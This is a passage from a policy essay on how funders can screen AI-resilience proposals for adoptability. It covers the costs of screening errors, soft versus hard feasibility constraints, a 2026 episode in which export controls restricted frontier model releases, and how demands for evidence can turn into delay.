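| Would it work? | Android's memory flaws fell sharply, but mainly because new code was safer | Evidence for Rust, judgement for translating old code | Yes, by an uncertain amount |
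| Who decides? | Each library's maintainers, then the distributions and companies that use it | Evidence from Linux and Ubuntu | Incomplete until the plan names libraries |
| Who pays? | Philanthropic grants to explore the idea; $100 million still to find; no source for upkeep after year five | Evidence | Not yet |
| Who gains? | Mostly users; maintainers get fewer flaws but a new language to learn | Judgement | Weak motive for maintainers |
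| Who can block it? | Maintainers can refuse, distributions can keep the old version, users can put off updating | Evidence that some object, judgement on how many | Serious, but a distribution can sometimes go round a maintainer |
| What routine carries it? | Ordinary updates, if a distribution makes the switch | Evidence from Ubuntu | Good through distributions, poor otherwise |
| Would adopters keep it? | Only if someone who knows Rust looks after each library | Judgement | Unknown |

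The overall verdict is to change the proposal and then pursue it. Dropping it would be a mistake, because the technical answers are fairly strong and the break-even point is low. But $100 million is too much to commit while the plan names no library whose maintainers want a translation. The verdict on routines deserves the most weight. US cities usually kept reworded versions of letters they already sent, and usually dropped new letters. Replacing a tool that a distribution already ships resembles rewording an existing letter, while a separate Rust library that every user must find and install is more like a new one.

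A better first stage would cover ten libraries. If they average 50,000 lines, translating them would cost about $500,000 at the proposal's rate. Before translation begins, someone should spend two weeks asking each library's maintainers how many hours a week they could give to review, who would look after the Rust version, and whether they would prefer proofs about their existing code. The funder should also ask one distribution to commit to shipping the new version if it passes all the old tests and runs for six months without a serious fault. If no distribution will commit and fewer than three of the ten groups of maintainers want a translation, the funder should offer the money for proofs and patches first.

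## What a screen costs when it is wrong

It is easy to make a screen too strict without noticing. The one-page screen of The Great Refactor ended with advice to change the project and then pursue it. A stricter funder could fill in the same page and drop the project, and nobody would ever learn whether that was a mistake, because nobody would run the project. By contrast, a funder who approves a project that no institution adopts will eventually see the unused result.

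### Counting both mistakes

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 27 of which are adoptable, and the screen passes 80% of the adoptable proposals and 30% of the rest. US cities adopted 27% of tested nudges, and we use that rate here, though it is probably too high for AI resilience.

| | Adoptable | Not adoptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen passes | 21.6 | 21.9 | 43.5 |
| Screen rejects | 5.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
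| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

About half of the proposals that pass the screen are adoptable, compared with 27% of the original pile, but the screen also rejects about five adoptable proposals. If only 12 of the 100 proposals were adoptable, which is the rate for new messages in the US cities, the same screen would pass 36, and 27% of those would be adoptable. The funder might then blame the screen, even though it would be no worse at telling adoptable proposals from the rest.

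The 80% and 30% are assumptions, and no funder seems to have measured these rates for its own screen. The city trials allow a rough check. Forecasters expected cities to adopt nudges with statistically significant results. A screen based on statistical significance would have passed 50% of the nudges that cities adopted and 43% of those they didn't, which is barely better than chance. A screen based on whether the city already sent the message would have passed 70% of the adopted nudges and 13% of the others. But that rule comes from the same data, so it would probably do worse on a new set of projects.

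### When a lenient screen is better

Suppose that each project costs $1 million and each adoptable project the screen passes is worth $3 million. A more lenient screen passes 95% of the adoptable proposals and 60% of the rest. It rescues about four of the five lost projects, but the funder pays for 26 more projects. The change is worthwhile if each rescued project is worth more than about $6.4 million ($26 million divided by 4.05). The table shows the funder's net gain for different values of the lost projects.

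| Value of each lost project | Strict screen | Lenient screen | No screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $21 million | $8 million | −$19 million |
| $10 million | $21 million | $36 million | $19 million |
| $30 million | $21 million | $117 million | $127 million |

Above about $23 million, the funder does best with no screen at all.

So it matters a good deal whether the lost projects are unusually valuable. They might be, because a screen favours small changes to existing routines, which may do little against a large threat. Kremer's portfolio also shows that a few successes can account for nearly all of the benefit. But his big successes were mostly cheap and used existing distribution, and a good screen selects for both features. In the US cities, the possible gain from new messages was somewhat smaller than the gain from existing ones. So there is little sign that screens usually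 reject the best projects. A funder should want a specific reason to think a rejected project is worth many times the average, such as a credible claim that it would stop a pandemic early.

Leniency is also harder to justify when money is short. If the funder can afford only 40 projects, it gets about 20 adoptable ones by choosing from those that pass the strict screen, and about 15 by choosing from those that pass the lenient screen. Each lost project would then have to be worth about $9.5 million, instead of $6.4 million, to justify leniency. A funder with billions to spend and few good applications should therefore be more lenient than a small foundation with more good applications than it can fund.

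A funder can check for wrongly rejected projects by funding a few rejected proposals at random. With the numbers above, about two in every 20 would be adoptable. If six in 20 were, the screen would be wrongly rejecting far more projects than the funder had assumed. A cheaper check is to look up the rejected proposals three years later and see whether anyone else got them adopted.

### Feasibility can change

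This arithmetic treats each proposal as permanently adoptable or unadoptable. In a 2012 article on political feasibility, the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith separate hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule a proposal out. Soft constraints, which are economic, institutional or cultural, make success less likely, but people can loosen them with effort.

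Nearly all the gaps that a screen finds are soft, meaning that people could decide to close them. A board can create a budget line, a legislature can grant an authority, and, as Bowen pointed out, officials can change their minds. By contrast, once thousands of people have downloaded an AI model's weights, no agency can get every copy back. This distinction stops a funder from recording a project as infeasible when nobody has asked the treasurer for the money. However, a soft gap can still be very hard to close. A school district could raise taxes to pay for cleaner air, but a funder with a two-year grant can't count on it.

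A screen's prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If every funder rejects a proposal because no institution wants it, nobody will draft it, estimate its cost or explain it to the people who might have wanted it.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why timing matters so much, drawing on 247 interviews he held over four years with people involved in US health and transport policy. He described three streams that flow more or less separately: the problems officials notice, the solutions specialists work on, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the streams meet, and usually closes soon. A screen run in an ordinary month measures whether institutions would adopt a project when no window is open.

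Milton Friedman wrote in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas already available. He concluded that economists should keep alternatives alive until "the politically impossible becomes the politically inevitable". He had argued for floating exchange rates in 1953, and the major currencies floated in 1973.

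Neither argument helps a funder decide which ideas to keep. Many ideas are never adopted, even after decades, and prefaces don't mention them. Kingdon also found that specialists had usually got their colleagues used to an idea beforehand, and that ideas survived among them partly because they looked technically workable and affordable. So even on his account, someone has screened most proposals before the window opens. Some windows are also scheduled, such as a budget or the renewal of a law, so a proposer can prepare for them.

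### A power that looked infeasible in June 2026

In the spring of 2026, a plan for the US government to decide which AI models companies may release would have failed most screens. President Trump had opposed this kind of regulation. In May he postponed signing even a mild order on AI because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models up to a month before release, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

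Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

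Lawyers had considered such powers well before this. In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* asked whether the government could track and license advanced AI without a new law. Its short answer was no, but it ranked the existing powers by how useful they would be and how likely the government was to use them. It put export controls second and judged new uses of them "likely in the near future". It also explained that Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without the usual months of rulemaking, as it did with the chip maker Nvidia in 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already argued in July 2023 that long-standing export rules against helping others to build weapons could address some threats from AI.

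Commentators in June 2026 focused mostly on the order itself. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* concluded that the order "slams the door" on an approval agency for AI, though it built a foundation for one. Four days before the letter, J. Benton Heath wrote in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. He may well be right, but Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 export statute, and Heath himself had described export controls as one of the administration's favourite techniques. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order a disguised licensing system on the day it was signed, which was close to right.

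The people who forecast better asked which official could act immediately, and under what existing power. Those who asked whether the country was ready for licensing were more pessimistic, and they were also right, since Congress passed no licensing law. A licensing law needs dozens of approvals in its decision chain, while the letter may have needed very few. A screen that tested only the law would have missed the letter, which was the version the government used.

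The episode is weaker evidence that anything can become feasible. People remember it because it was surprising, and most infeasible proposals stay infeasible. The legal basis is also doubtful. Rozenshtein calls it plausible, but notes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and that foreign customers' use of American software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called the export rules a strained fit. The control also ended after 18 days, so it doesn't count as adoption in the strict sense. The continuing practice of asking before a release comes closer, but the government could drop it as easily as it started it.

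The government also adopted a poor version of the idea. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes an arbitrary system that applies after the fact. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the flaw behind the order was, and they had no agreed test to settle it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was unknown about the government's still unpublished framework, including which models it covers.

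### Advocates or drafts

People in AI policy disagree about what was missing, and so about where the next grant should go. One camp thinks there are plenty of good ideas but too few people promoting them. Some advocates keep lists of "orphaned" policies, which researchers have published but nobody has taken to the officials who could act. In 2021, for example, researchers suggested that the US Justice Department issue a waiver letting AI companies discuss minimum safety standards without breaking competition law. Four years later, no one seemed to have written the letter for an official to sign.

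The best numbers for this camp come from Dickens, who reviewed the field for Rethink Priorities. He estimated that work on getting AI safety measures implemented receives less than 10% as much money as research, and cited a count of LinkedIn profiles with about three governance researchers for every advocate. He also pointed to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it. These are quick estimates, and Dickens says he has no background in policy. A shortage of advocates also doesn't prove that more advocates would succeed. But the history of DNA synthesis screening fits his view fairly well, since experts knew roughly what to do by 2006 and Congress still hasn't required it.

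The other camp replies that advocates need something workable to advocate, and its best evidence is what happened in June 2026. For a few weeks the government badly wanted a way to judge dangerous models, but nobody could give it standards that officials and companies had already accepted. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, even the administration didn't seem to know what a company would have to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress now wants Congress to write a law that includes disclosure, review by judges and a temporary power to restrict models. Those are mostly drafting problems that someone could have worked on in 2024.

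Drafting also uncovers facts about adopters. One group in Washington wrote a model bill on AI and found that congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed office. To answer, the group had to study the departments' structure. It learned from NIST employees that the agency did not want to enforce AI safety rules, which a survey of technical experts would not have revealed.

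The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Dickens's list of top projects includes both talking to policymakers and writing legislation, so he counts drafting as part of the neglected work. Both sides think too little work goes into the step between a research paper and a meeting with policymakers. They still disagree about the order of the work. Some researchers worry that advocates will lock in a bad rule or turn a political party against the subject. Dickens answers that legislatures can amend a weak law, and that he found peaceful protests tended to raise public support. But a protest is rather different from a meeting with a minister's staff, so the worry seems reasonable for an untested policy.

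A funder can use the screen to decide what each project needs, without settling the question for the whole field. If the adopter is willing but has nothing to sign, the project needs a drafter. If a good draft has been online for two years and no official has seen it, the project needs an advocate. If a project has neither a draft nor an advocate, the draft should usually come first, because it costs less and makes the first meeting more useful.

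### When a request for evidence becomes a delay

Every part of a screen requires evidence, and someone who dislikes a project can always ask for more. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn about this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describing how industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change called for further research while the harm continued. A former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped run such a campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

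Casper and colleagues want policymakers to take evidence into account. They distinguish rules that limit what a developer may do from rules about how the developer does it, much as food law can ban an ingredient or merely require a label. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to pass the lighter kind of rule now, because registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers would produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 such measures they list, they count nine that the EU had fully enacted as of February 2025, compared with one each in the UK and the US, so a measure that can be adopted in the EU may still be stalled in the US.

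Their historical cases all involve warnings that proved right. A fair test would also count the times when waiting saved a government from a bad rule, but they don't attempt one. They also call the cost of registering a model practically negligible, which may be true for a large developer but doesn't help a legislator get enough votes. Their argument is about evidence of risk, not evidence that an institution would adopt something, but the same delaying tactic would work just as well against a resilience project. A company that doesn't want outside assessors can welcome a survey, then suggest an exercise, then a pilot, and delay for two years without ever refusing.

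A funder can make this harder by setting an end date before the screen begins. Anyone who asks for another study should also say which result would change their mind. If no result would, the study is only a delay and the funder should skip it. The amount of proof required should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. A few phone calls are enough for an AI incident reporting form, because the agency can withdraw it next year, but a $100 million programme needs much more evidence.

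### Now, after a crisis, or never

A screen works better with three verdicts than with two, because with only two the funder has to treat an early proposal like a hopeless one.

| Verdict | When it applies | What to pay for | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | A named adopter has the authority, money and motive, or could soon get them | A pilot or a conditional commitment | When the pilot ends |
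| After a crisis | The project would work, but someone who can refuse has no reason to agree yet | Draft text, a cost estimate and a contact at the adopter | Every year, and within days of a relevant incident |
| Never | A hard constraint rules it out, or every version that an adopter would accept is useless | Nothing, but publish the reason | If somebody disputes the reason |

Keeping a proposal ready is usually cheap. Suppose it costs $100,000 over five years, and there is a 10% chance each year of a crisis that makes officials interested. The chance of at least one such crisis over the five years is about 41%. If having a finished draft raises the chance of adoption in that crisis from 5% to 25%, it raises the overall chance of adoption by about eight percentage points. The draft is worth its cost if adoption would bring more than about $1.2 million in benefits. The probabilities are invented,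 but a resilience project that couldn't plausibly bring that much benefit probably wasn't worth proposing.

Labelling a project "after a crisis" can easily become a way of discarding it. To prevent that, the entry should name the kind of event, the official who would act and the document that official would sign. For control over AI model releases, a funder could have written most of this in 2024. The event was the arrival of a model with serious hacking ability, the official worked in the Commerce Department's export office, and the document was a letter that the Institute for Law & AI had already described. The letter still needed an attached page of standards, with a way for the company to appeal.
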